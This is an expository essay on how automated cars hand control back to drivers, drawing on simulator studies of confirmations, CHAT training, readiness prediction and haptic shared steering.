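The value of a confirmation depends on how much more often aware drivers give it than unaware ones. The numbers here are invented to show the effect. Suppose that 80% of drivers are aware of the traffic when the car asks them to take over, and that 99% of the aware drivers and 90% of the unaware ones press the button. The probability that a driver who presses is aware is then

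(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.815.

The press has raised the estimate from 80% to only about 81.5%, because almost everyone presses. Now suppose that the car asks a question instead, and that 95% of aware drivers and 20% of unaware ones answer correctly. The probability that a driver who answers correctly is aware is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 0.95.

The table applies the same invented rates to 1,000 takeovers. It adds a bad question, such as one about the weather on a sunny day, which 70% of unaware drivers get right.

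| Check | Aware drivers who pass (of 800) | Unaware drivers who pass (of 200) | Share of those passing who are aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 792 | 180 | 81.5% |
| Good question | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Predictable question | 760 | 140 | 84.4% |

The predictable question is hardly better than the button. It also stops 40 aware drivers from taking over, compared with eight for the button, because some people mishear or hesitate. If the car can keep driving and ask again, this delays them by only a few seconds.

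A second good question would raise the figure to nearly 99% if the results of the two questions were independent, but in practice they would not be. A driver who has looked only at the road ahead can name both the colour and the type of the car in front, so the second answer adds almost nothing. A question about the lane behind her would add more.

The calculation treats awareness as something a driver either has or lacks. But a correct answer about the left lane is strong evidence that she knows what is in that lane, and much weaker evidence that she knows what is in the right one. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of questions, which may prompt her to look. A driver who knew nothing about the left lane when she heard the question may know what is in it by the time she answers, whereas pressing a button gives her no reason to check.

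### Time, annoyance and urgent takeovers

If each question and answer took four seconds, which is a guess, five of them would take 20 seconds, and a car at 70 mph would travel 626 metres in that time. This matters little before a planned exit, because the car can start asking half a minute earlier or wait for a quiet stretch of road, much as air traffic controllers hand over when they are less busy. But the answers go out of date. A lane that was empty at the first question may have a motorcycle in it by the fifth, so the question about traffic should come last.

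Annoyance may be harder to deal with than time. The pairs in Southampton tired of read-back within six handovers, and a commuter would face her car's questions twice a day for years. She would learn which answers the car accepted, and would probably reduce the number of questions if she could. The questions would have to change with the traffic to prevent rote answers, and the car would need correct answers to compare with hers. It would also need an alternative to speech for drivers who are deaf or cannot speak clearly.

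Designers must also decide what the car does when a driver answers wrongly. A car that hands over regardless, as Clark's did, can use a wrong answer only as a reason to give another warning. A car that refuses would have to keep driving and eventually stop, even though the driver may be capable of driving and just bad at answering questions. It could refuse only the button press, because she must still be able to take over by steering or braking if she sees a danger that the car has missed.

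An urgent takeover may leave no time for questions. UN Regulation 157 normally guarantees the driver only ten seconds before the car may begin to stop, and five questions would take twice that. Steeri did not invite questions in emergencies. A short statement, such as "There is a stopped car ahead and the left lane is blocked," takes about three seconds and informs the driver without requiring her to prove that she has understood. She can listen while she looks up and reaches for the wheel, but if she has to compose an answer, she may start braking later.

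## A week of repeated handovers, and training for them

A commuter who takes over from her car twice a day will do it more than 400 times a year, but most researchers study each driver on a single day. For *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (2019), Burnett, Large and Salanitri of the University of Nottingham had 49 people use a driving simulator on five consecutive weekdays to see how their behaviour changed as handovers became familiar. The RAC Foundation, a British charity that researches motoring policy, funded the work.

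### Five commutes in a simulator

Most of the drivers were staff or postgraduates at the university, and the drivers' average age was 32. Each day they sat in a stationary Audi TT in front of a wraparound screen and travelled from "home" to "work" in about half an hour. They drove for the first five minutes, then joined a dual carriageway where the car could drive itself at about 70 mph for about 20 minutes. For the last five minutes, they drove into a city themselves.

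On the dual carriageway, the car's display showed that automation was available, and the driver accepted by saying something like "Autocar: start automated driving". In this offer-and-confirm handover, drivers accepted within about eight seconds on average.

The takeover ran on a timer instead. A minute before the end of the automated stretch, the car told the driver to prepare to drive, and 50 seconds later it told her to resume control. Ten seconds after that it stopped driving, whether or not she had responded. If she asked for control early, the ten-second countdown started immediately. The study therefore shows how people use a fixed period of notice, and gives only indirect evidence of how they would confirm in a request-and-confirm handover.

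The researchers let drivers bring anything they liked and told them only that they might have to resume driving and would get appropriate notice. More than 80% used a smartphone, and up to a quarter read books or papers. Some worked on laptops or tablets, sometimes propped against the steering wheel. One person slept on Wednesday and two on Friday. The mix of activities hardly changed during the week, but drivers became more absorbed in them. The share of the automated drive they spent looking at the road fell from about a third on Monday to less than a fifth by Friday.

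Trust started high, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and was significantly higher from Wednesday onwards than on Tuesday. An emergency takeover on Thursday did not reduce it. Drivers rated their understanding of the situation higher after Monday, even though they were looking at the road less. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues suggest that these ratings reflect familiarity with the automated car more than awareness of the traffic. A driver who confirms that she is ready is also judging herself, and could likewise mistake familiarity with the car for awareness of the traffic.

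### Better steering, later preparation

Burnett and colleagues compared videos of the Monday and Friday takeovers. Except in the last row, the table shows what drivers did from the "prepare to drive" message until the car stopped driving.

| Measure | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first look at the road | 7 s | 4 s |
| Average gap before the second look | 4 s | 7 s |
| Average time to put both hands on the wheel | 16 s | 20 s |
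| Drivers still using or packing away their things | 14 | 17 |
| Drivers looking at the road when the car stopped driving | 22 | 39 |
| Drivers who were visibly or audibly startled | 26 | 6 |
| Average distance from the lane centre in the next ten seconds | Up to 2 m or more | About 0.5 to 0.8 m |

Some of these differences, such as the increase from 14 drivers to 17, are small enough to be chance, but the fall in startled drivers is much harder to explain that way.

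Steering improved most clearly. On Monday the average driver drifted more than two metres to the left within three seconds of taking over, which put the car partly in the next lane, and was still well off-centre after ten seconds. On Tuesday and Wednesday the average driver needed about eight seconds to return fully to the lane. On Thursday and Friday drivers stayed inside it. Large and colleagues doubt that the drift was a deliberate lane change, because drivers steered back to where they had started.

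Practice in taking over probably explains some of this improvement, but so may practice in the simulator. No comparison group drove the route all week without automation. Even on Thursday, when drivers kept closest to the lane centre, their lane position varied about 13 centimetres more in the ten seconds after the takeover than in manual driving earlier that day. Thursday's takeover happened in fog, which could account for part of the difference.

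Drivers seem to have learned the timing of the handover over the week. By Friday, a typical driver looked up sooner when the car prompted her to prepare, went back to her phone for longer, and then watched the road as the handover approached. Burnett and colleagues noticed that drivers who kept returning to their devices were using the car's display as a timer. Drivers who asked for control early did so about 18 seconds after the first message, and this time showed no clear trend over the week.

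This is efficient when the road is clear, but it leaves less time to learn what the traffic is doing. On Monday, two drivers took more than a minute to put both hands on the wheel, and on Friday four did. By then the car had stopped driving. Three of those four had a countdown on the display, which may have encouraged them to wait.

The drivers got better at the physical part of a takeover. It is unclear whether they knew more about the traffic, because the researchers asked them to rate their own awareness but never tested it, and analysed mirror checks only for Thursday.

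### Prompts in the fog

On Thursday the simulated car entered thick fog partway along the dual carriageway and gave ten seconds' notice instead of the usual minute. The researchers used this emergency to compare two kinds of takeover message, which drivers had seen in their routine form all week. About half of the drivers saw a message to check for hazards, with a countdown and an animation that highlighted the mirrors and the road ahead. The others saw a message that simply told them to take control.

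The message to check for hazards led to significantly more glances at the side mirrors. About 36% of the drivers who saw it checked both side mirrors, while in the other group about 4% checked the left one and nobody checked the right. The groups did not differ in checks of the rear-view mirror. The exact percentages are uncertain because they fit groups of 22 and 27 drivers, but the group sizes in the report add up to 25 and 24.

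Almost two-thirds of the drivers therefore failed to check both side mirrors, even when the car had just prompted them to look for hazards. This was partly excusable because traffic was sparse, they did not need to change lanes, and they had good reason to keep looking ahead in the fog.

Some drivers in the experiment also saw a display of the car's readiness to drive. It was a picture of the car's sensors in green, amber or red, where amber meant a possible fault and red a failure. The researchers did not explain the colours. When the fog came, the picture turned red and a voice announced "fog detected". Drivers with this display looked at the road and got at least one hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than those without it, but they checked their mirrors no more often. The display may have helped them understand that the car was about to stop driving, without showing them anything about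 the vehicles around them. A real car might be unable to determine the state of its sensors so clearly.

### Check, assess, take over

The Nottingham researchers concluded that drivers needed to learn what to do between the request and the takeover. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, tested a routine called CHAT, short for "CHeck, Assess and Takeover". It has three steps:

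- Check yourself, then look for hazards, and check all the mirrors and the blind spot.
- Assess your position, the road, the situation and what you will have to do next.
- Take over the controls.

CHAT is meant to work like "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", which British learner drivers practise until it becomes automatic. Lists learned by rote are quick to recall under pressure, as pilots' checklists show, but they are hard to adapt without knowing the reason for each item. Shaw and colleagues therefore combined the routine with an explanation of it.

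Eleven drivers worked through narrated slides on a computer. The first half explained the levels of automation, the limits of a Level 3 car, and what the driver has to do. The second half taught CHAT using an overhead picture of a motorway. The drivers imagined they were in a blue car that had just issued a takeover request and looked for the vehicles that mattered. They then heard an expert commentary on which vehicles these were and how they might move.

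Another 13 drivers read a printed manual that the researchers had modelled on Tesla's. It described the car's functions, listed their limits and gave many warnings. Both groups had 15 minutes for the training, then took a short practice drive that included a takeover. They rated the slides and the manual about equally engaging and useful.

Each driver then made one simulated journey with about ten minutes of automation, and again chose what to do during it. The researchers had told the drivers that the car would hand back control and that they would then have to move left and take the next exit. When the car prompted the driver to prepare, another car appeared and tailgated for a minute. The tailgating car was visible in the mirrors but dropped back as the driver took over.

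| Measure (averages unless stated) | CHAT group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the request and the takeover | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| First look at the road or a mirror after the request | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before finally leaving the other activity | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
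| Delay between the last mirror check and starting to change lanes | 4.3 s | 2.2 s |

The finding about the tailgating car is the most important because it comes closest to testing what drivers knew about the traffic. In the manual group, four drivers glanced at the rear-view mirror during the takeover period, but only three noticed the car. Counting mirror glances with a camera would therefore have overestimated how many drivers knew the car was there.

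### What the training left unchanged

Training made no significant difference to people's acceleration, lane position, number of steering corrections, or how close they came to hitting another vehicle after taking over. This fits the Stanford experiment, where steering improved only with practice. CHAT taught people where to look, but their steering might have needed several more takeovers to improve.

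The drivers' ratings of their situational awareness did not differ significantly between the groups either. The CHAT group's ratings were somewhat higher, and a sample of 24 drivers could easily be too small to detect a real difference. But most of the manual group had failed to notice a car that tailgated them for a minute, and they still rated their awareness about as highly as the trained drivers did. If the car had asked both groups whether they were ready, they might have given much the same answer.

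Trained drivers felt more rushed. Their trust in the automation stayed at its pre-training level, while the manual group's trust rose. Shaw and colleagues see this rise as a warning sign, because one uneventful journey had made people more confident without teaching them the car's limits.

They interpret the longer delay before the lane change as caution. It could also be a weakness, because a mirror check goes out of date. A motorcycle in the next lane going 10 mph faster than the driver gains about 19 metres in 4.3 seconds and about 10 metres in 2.2. The trained drivers checked their mirrors more often during the lane change, though, which reduces this risk.

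A more serious difficulty is that the slides told drivers they were responsible for the car's actions throughout the journey and had to stay aware of the wider traffic situation. Neither SAE's definition of Level 3 nor British law requires such supervision. The CHAT group checked a mirror about once every 16 seconds while the car drove itself, and some of the benefit may have come from drivers who never really stopped supervising. When the request came, five of the 11 CHAT drivers had no other activity to put down, compared with three of the 13 in the manual group.

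This does not account for the tailgating result, because the other car appeared only after the handover request. But the experiment would be worth repeating with slides that tell drivers they may stop watching until they get a request.

The minute's notice also matters, because trained drivers took an average of 9.1 seconds to look up and finish with what they were doing. With only the ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally guarantees, they would have had less than a second left to check and assess. They would presumably hurry if they knew they had ten seconds, but the experiment does not show how much of the routine they would still complete.

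### Habit or ignorance

A driver might confirm without checking anything because pressing the button has become a habit after hundreds of requests, or because she never knew what to check. If the cause is habit, her checks should be good at first and then get worse. If she never knew what to check, they should be poor from the start and improve when someone tells her.

The Monday results suggest that drivers' inattention came from ignorance more than boredom. Fewer than half were looking at the road when the car stopped driving, and 14 had still been using or packing away their things after the first message. They had never taken over from this car before, so they could not have been bored by its requests. The CHAT results also support this explanation, since 15 minutes of instruction changed where people looked.

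These drivers were all experienced and knew how to use a mirror, but they probably didn't know that they should use it before taking over, while the car was still driving. Shaw and colleagues also believe that the drivers in the five-day study did not understand their role, rather than deliberately neglecting it. What drivers learn beforehand can evidently do harm as well as good. Shaw and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues in which people given information designed to raise their trust in the car took over worse and crashed more often than people given information that lowered it.

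Ignorance does not explain the drivers' behavior on Thursday as well. Those whose display told them to check for hazards had seen similar advice on three previous days, yet most still did not check both side mirrors. They may have stopped taking the message seriously because no hazard had ever followed it. But nobody counted their mirror checks on Monday, so we can't tell whether they checked more often when the message was new.

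Drivers looked up sooner on Friday than on Monday, so they were still noticing the message, but they had learned that it did not yet require them to do anything. This is not quite habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal. It could undermine a confirmation just as much, because a driver who has learned that requests are routine may press the button at the last moment after a brief look ahead.

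Five or six takeovers are also too few to show what happens after a year of commuting. Ignorance may matter most in the first week and habit later. To separate their effects, researchers could give trained and untrained drivers a request-and-confirm car for several months and record which mirrors they checked before each confirmation. If the trained drivers began well and then stopped checking, more instruction would probably help little, and a spoken question about the traffic might help more.

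### Training the driver or designing the car

By 2024 the British insurers wanted cars that needed as little training as possible. Their reasons, such as people borrowing cars and software being updated, apply mainly to knowledge about a particular model. They apply less to CHAT, which would be much the same in any car. The CHAT group learned the simulator's controls only during the practice drive, but checked their mirrors more often than the people who had read the manual.

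A sensible approach would be to teach every driver the looking routine and design the controls so that nobody needs training to use them. However, a general routine leaves out some of what a driver needs to know about her own car. CHAT does not include checking whether distance control or steering assistance is still running after she takes over, so the car would have to make that obvious.

Teaching every driver to handle handovers would be slow, because about 40 million people in the UK hold a driving licence and most passed their test before anyone considered teaching this. Some instructors may also need persuading. Shaw and colleagues interviewed ten experienced drivers and driving instructors, who could not name any new operating skill that automated cars would require. Most thought ordinary driver training would be enough, and one said that "if you can drive a full car, you can drive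 'half a car'".

A message on the display reaches any driver, including someone who has just hired the car. Shaw and colleagues recommend combining training with design, and they chose a short acronym partly so that a car could display it during a takeover. Trained drivers would then get a reminder when they need it, and untrained drivers would at least see that they should check something.

Training might also change how people use a display. In the five-day study, most of the drivers who were slowest to take hold of the wheel on Friday had a countdown. Everyone in the CHAT experiment had a countdown, but the trained drivers did not use it as extra time on their phones. They had made only one practice takeover, though, and might have learned to do so by the end of a week.

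Shaw and colleagues planned to study whether drivers remember CHAT and keep using it, and whether it helps a more varied group of people. Their experiment tested drivers immediately after the lesson, when the routine was fresh and they could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see. *How will drivers and passengers interact in future automated vehicles* (Large, Harvey and Burnett, 2024), a later study by the Nottingham group, involved 17 drivers who made several trips, each with a front-seat passenger. This is closer to how people travel, since conversation can also distract drivers from a takeover request, but the study still used a simulator. Showing that CHAT works on real roads would require testing drivers there months after they learned it, on trips where they need to take a real exit.

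## Measuring readiness instead of asking for it

Training and spoken questions work only if the driver cooperates. A car could instead use sensors to estimate whether she is able to take over. The availability checks in UN Regulation 157 are a simple version of this, monitoring for signs that the driver is awake. A readiness estimate goes further by predicting how she will respond to a request, sometimes before the car makes it.

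### Three predictions from ten seconds of data

In *DeepTake*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues (2020) tried to predict whether a driver would take over, how quickly, and how well. Drivers in a simulator read, used their phones, talked to an experimenter or did sums while the car drove itself. They wore eye-tracking glasses and a device that measured heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when stress makes a person sweat.

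The researchers combined these signals with the car's speed, lane position, controls and distance from any hazard. They also included what the driver was doing and her answers to questionnaires about workload and stress. They calculated features from the ten seconds before each takeover request, such as how long she had looked at her phone, and trained a small neural network for each prediction. A neural network adjusts its internal weights until its outputs match the labels on its training examples, so its predictions depend on how the researchers chose those labels.

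| Prediction | What the label recorded | Categories | Accuracy | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether she takes over | Whether she pressed two steering wheel buttons together before reaching the incident | Yes or no | 96% | 92% |
| How quickly | Time from the request to that press | Under 2.6 s, 2.6 to 6.1 s, over 6.1 s | 93% | 73% |
| How well | How far the car then moved sideways | Under 3.5 m (low), 3.5 to 7 m (high), over 7 m and up to 10 m (medium) | 83% | 82% |

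The first two rows are predictions of the driver's confirmation. They could help a car decide when to ask her, but even a perfect prediction is no better evidence of awareness than the confirmation itself.

The label for whether the driver takes over can also misrepresent an attentive driver. Of the 15 incidents in each set, six had genuine alarms, six had false alarms, and three were hazards with no alarm. An attentive driver who heard a false alarm, looked up and sensibly let the car continue would apparently be labelled as having no intention to take over.

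The third prediction is more relevant because it concerns how the driver handles the car. But the scenarios did not account for surrounding traffic. A driver who swerved into the next lane without checking it could get the top rating, while one who braked to a stop in her own lane would get the lowest.

All three predictions use only data from before the request, so they cannot reflect whether the driver then checks her mirrors. At Nottingham, the trained drivers did this, but most of the untrained drivers did not.

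### What "ready" has meant

Researchers have defined readiness in different ways, so their accuracy figures are hard to compare. Among the earlier systems that Pakdamanian and colleagues compared with their own, Braunagel and colleagues' system classified readiness correctly 79% of the time, based on how well people drove after taking over. Du and colleagues' system reached 70%, based on drivers' own ratings of their takeovers. A system trained on such ratings would learn drivers' misjudgments of themselves, such as those of the Nottingham drivers who missed the tailgating car.

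Other researchers have relied on observers to judge readiness. Deo and Trivedi trained a system on ratings by people who watched video of the driver. In *Driver-Net* (2025), three cameras filmed 30 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Two expert reviewers studied 540 sets of clips, each 10 to 25 seconds long, and judged whether the driver was ready in the final frame, about two seconds after a takeover request.

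The reviewers considered the driver's overall behaviour and situation rather than a single glance at the road, but they still had to infer her awareness from the outside. A driver who faces forwards with her hands near the wheel while still composing a reply to an email could look ready to both of them, and a system that matched their labels perfectly would make the same mistake.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) recorded 57 drivers in a simulator from 30 seconds before each takeover request until they had finished changing lanes, and had them rate their own situational awareness. Researchers can use these data to compare how aware drivers feel with how well they drive, but the ratings do not test what drivers know.

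To predict awareness itself, researchers would need a label other than a button press or somebody's impression, such as whether the driver could correctly say what was in the next lane when she confirmed. They would have to interrupt many takeovers to ask. Eye movements might then be useful inputs, since where drivers look before a takeover is associated with how aware they are.

### New drivers and real roads

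Pakdamanian and colleagues describe about two million observations, but most are repeated readings from the same few seconds. The total comes from 2,560 readings for each of 765 incidents, which involved only 17 drivers. The researchers recruited 20 drivers aged 18 to 30 through their university and excluded three because of missing data.

Testing a system on the same people whose data trained it can make it look better than it is, because it may have learned their individual habits. The researchers guarded against this by keeping each driver's data in a single group during cross-validation, in which a system is repeatedly trained on some groups and tested on another. But dividing 17 drivers into ten groups leaves only one or two people in each. All of them were young, none had used an automated car before, and they all met the same five types of situation. The results are weak evidence of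 how well the system would work for a 70-year-old, or for someone whose heart rate is unusual because of medication.

The simulator consisted of a 30-inch monitor and a gaming wheel, and drivers faced 45 incidents in about an hour. They also knew that the car might fail to warn them and that they were responsible for its safety at all times. They therefore had more reason to keep looking up than a commuter in a Level 3 car. Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that performance may differ in other scenarios and on real roads, and recommend leaving the questionnaires out of a version used on the road.

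They cite an earlier attempt by Berghöfer and colleagues (2018) to predict takeover times in real driving. Their own drivers all used simulators, as did the drivers in *Driver-Net* and the 57 in *Multidimensional Assessment*. A stronger test would be to train a system on one group of people and test it on different people in ordinary cars, with varied seats, sunglasses and lighting.

The choice of sensors affects how likely a system is to pass that test. Liang and colleagues rate steering and pedal sensors, and sensors that observe the road, as widely validated inputs for predicting takeover time. They rate wearable devices as "emerging" and recommend treating them as optional, because noise and movement can disturb the signal. They are inconsistent about driver-facing cameras. A table lists visual attention as emerging, but the text calls it consistently validated and ready for use. They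 want researchers to test predictions in new contexts and to remove inputs one at a time to see which matter.

Even a perfect prediction of response time would determine only part of the notice a driver needs. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended notice was on average six seconds longer than that. Response time therefore made up less than a third of the recommended notice. The rest was margin, which the car has to set before the outcome of the takeover is known.

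### The driver's state and the hazard ahead

How a takeover goes also depends on what the driver finds when she looks up. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared how the hazard and mental load affected 38 drivers in a simulator. Each driver met a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, and a crashed or stationary car blocking the left lane. She met each hazard three times: after no other task, after a conversation, and after a memory task in which she compared each item she heard with the one two places earlier.

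The researchers analysed the car's movements, drivers' ratings of their workload, heart rate, skin conductance, and blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which they measured by shining near-infrared light through the forehead. For each outcome they fitted a linear mixed-effects model. In simplified form,

*Y* = *m* + *b* + *e*,

where *m* is the average for that hazard and task, *b* is how much this driver usually differs from other drivers, and *e* is the remaining variation. The table shows the averages that follow from their model for the length of the manoeuvre, from the driver's first movement of the controls until she had dealt with the hazard.

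| Before the request | Pedestrian | Crashed car |
|---|---|---|
| No other task | 15.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Conversation | 14.6 s | 7.7 s |
| Memory task | 15.1 s | 9.0 s |

The hazard changed the length of the manoeuvre by about 6.5 seconds, while neither task changed it significantly. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian. With no other task, they averaged about 3.3 m/s², compared with 2.1 m/s² for the crashed car. A system that monitored only the driver would have missed the effect of the hazard, which was the largest in the experiment.

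Azimi and colleagues found that the hazard mattered much more than these two tasks, but their results do not show what share of a readiness prediction should come from the situation and what share from the driver. They did not report how much of the variation in manoeuvre length came from *b*, the differences between drivers. They also did not build a predictor or test one on new drivers. They treated heart rate and the other bodily signals as outcomes of the hazard and task, and did not use them to forecast the takeover.

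The size of the hazard effect is also uncertain. The pedestrian always came earlier in the experiment than the crashed car, so practice may explain some of the improvement, as the researchers acknowledge. A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, since a driver may have to wait to see what a pedestrian does. Timing also began at the driver's first input, so it excluded any delay before she responded.

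The tasks may have had little effect because they left drivers free to watch the road. In the DeepTake experiment, drivers' earlier activity did significantly affect their takeovers, and reading on a tablet had a larger effect than conversation. The commuter with her email is more like the drivers who read on a tablet. Azimi and colleagues caution that their results do not cover every kind of distraction.

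Their physiological measurements cast doubt on using a wristband to measure mental load. Drivers showed fewer skin conductance responses during the memory task and the conversation than when they had no extra task. They also rated the memory condition as less mentally demanding than the condition with no task. The researchers suggest that waiting for something to go wrong may itself be demanding, or that drivers neglected the tasks to watch the road. Under either explanation, it would have been wrong to infer from a low skin conductance signal that a driver's mind was unoccupied.

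The study also lacked usable sensor data for some drivers. The wrist device did not record the relevant part of the session for four drivers, and the researchers had to discard brain measurements from nine because of a mistake in collecting them. A car would need a rule for what to do when it has no reading, and treating every missing reading as an unready driver could make takeovers very tiresome.

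### Returning the steering gradually

The systems above estimate whether a driver is ready to take full control at once. A car could instead return the steering in stages and observe how the driver copes. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a modified SUV. "Haptic" means the driver feels the assistance, in this case as a turning force, or torque, on the steering wheel.

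Once the driver has her hands firmly on the wheel, the car uses a camera to classify her attention as high or low from her posture, gaze and blinking. It also estimates how stiffly her arms are holding the wheel, as a sign that her muscles are ready to steer. The car combines these measures into a low, medium or high rating of her ability, which limits her share of the steering to 30%, 60%, or 90 to 100%.

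The car then compares her actual steering with what the road requires. If *T*<sub>ref</sub> is the torque needed to stay on the intended path and *T*<sub>H</sub> is the torque she applies, her share is

*α* = min(*α*<sub>ref</sub>, *T*<sub>H</sub>/*T*<sub>ref</sub>),

where *α*<sub>ref</sub> is the limit set by her rating. Below 60%, the car guides her. It predicts how she will react to a push on the wheel and chooses one that should bring her steering closer to what is needed. Above 60%, it only assists, with small corrections to what she is already doing. It lets go when her rating is high and her share has stayed between 90% and 100% for 1.5 seconds.

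Suppose a bend needs 2 newton-metres of torque, and a driver whose limit is 90% applies 1.4. Her share is 70%, so the car is in the assistance phase. It adds 0.4 through the wheel to bring the total to 90%, and the automation supplies the last 0.2 directly to the steering mechanism, where she does not feel it. The car follows its intended path even though she has not steered quite enough.

Lv and colleagues tested the system with 26 drivers on a three-lane test area at 10 m/s, or about 22 mph. The drivers read news on a phone until the car asked them to take over, either on a bend or for a lane change. Cruise control stayed on, so they only had to steer. With the two-phase system, they reached stable steering in an average of 4.4 seconds in both tasks, compared with about eight seconds when the automation's steering force faded away. Steering also varied less between drivers with the two-phase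 system.

This is a promising way to address the problem in the Stanford experiment, where drivers could adapt to changed steering only by using it. A driver who steers too little or too much during the transfer can feel the correction while the car still keeps itself on course. However, the guidance is designed to bring her share up to its target, and the researchers timed how long that share took to reach 90% and stay there. The shorter time therefore partly shows that the controller worked as designed. The researchers did not test whether drivers knew more about the road.

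The test for letting go also works only on bends, because on a straight road *T*<sub>ref</sub> is close to zero and the ratio *T*<sub>H</sub>/*T*<sub>ref</sub> means very little. Lv and colleagues suggest that the car could instead let go once the driver's hands are on the wheel and the wheel has stayed near centre for a while. A driver on a straight motorway could pass that test while still reading.

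Emergencies are another difficulty, and Lv and colleagues did not test any. Their method assumes that the automation can still calculate the right path, which may not be true if the car is handing over because a sensor has failed. In their equations, the driver's torque and the car's two contributions always add up to *T*<sub>ref</sub>, so if the driver in the example suddenly applied 5 newton-metres to avoid a motorcycle that the car had missed, the car would cancel the extra 3. A version for real roads would need a separate way for her to override the car.

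### Refusing a ready driver and releasing an unready one

Any car that tests whether a driver is ready before handing over control can withhold it from someone who could have driven safely or give it to someone who cannot. A stricter test makes the second mistake less likely but the first more likely.

If *p* is the probability that the driver is ready, *U* the cost of releasing control to an unready driver and *R* the cost of refusing a ready one, releasing control is better when

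*p* > *U*/(*U* + *R*).

Before a planned exit, wrongly refusing to hand over control may only make the commuter drive to the next junction. If wrongly handing over is 99 times as bad, the car should be at least 99% sure that she is ready. But if the car has lost its view of the road and would have to stop in a live lane, refusing her is dangerous too. If the two mistakes are then equally bad, 50% is enough. The same driver could therefore be ready enough for a handover in the second situation but not in the first, so a single readiness score with a fixed pass mark would be a poor design.

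A highly accurate system can still give many false warnings. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 drivers, 50 would not respond to a request, and the system correctly classifies 96% of both those who would respond and those who would not. It flags 48 of the 50 who would not respond, but also 38 of the 950 who would. Of the 86 drivers it flags, 44% would have responded.

Those false warnings are tolerable if the car only asks a little earlier or tells the driver to put her phone down. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues propose the second in *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, their guidance for the Centre for Assuring Autonomy in York. If the system predicts that a driver will respond too slowly or steer too badly, the car should warn her to become less involved in what she is doing. Needless warnings are somewhat annoying, and drivers who get many of them may start to ignore them.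 Refusing to hand over on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

### When both are steering

Gradual transfer makes both mistakes less abrupt, because a driver whose readiness the car has overestimated still has some help for a few seconds. The drawback is that the driver's role no longer changes at a single moment, as it does under the insurers' scheme. In the system that Lv and colleagues tested, the driver might supply 30% of the steering at one moment and 70% a few seconds later, while cruise control still manages the speed.

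Responsibility for a crash during those seconds would be hard to assign under rules that depend on who was driving, and the driver might be unsure whether she was. Like the drivers in the Swedish experiment, she might wait for the car to act, especially if she feels the wheel turning correctly. In the haptic experiment, the dashboard showed "Please take over!" until the transfer was complete, so the message's disappearance was the only displayed sign that the driver was now steering alone.

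A designer could keep a clear change of role by transferring steering and legal responsibility separately. The driver's confirmation would start the shared steering, but the car would remain responsible until it stopped steering, when it would play a distinct sound and record the time. The insurers would then know when the handover happened, and the driver would have practised steering before she became responsible. But she would have to understand that pressing the button no longer makes her the driver, so the exchange would lose some of the simplicity that made the insurers want it.
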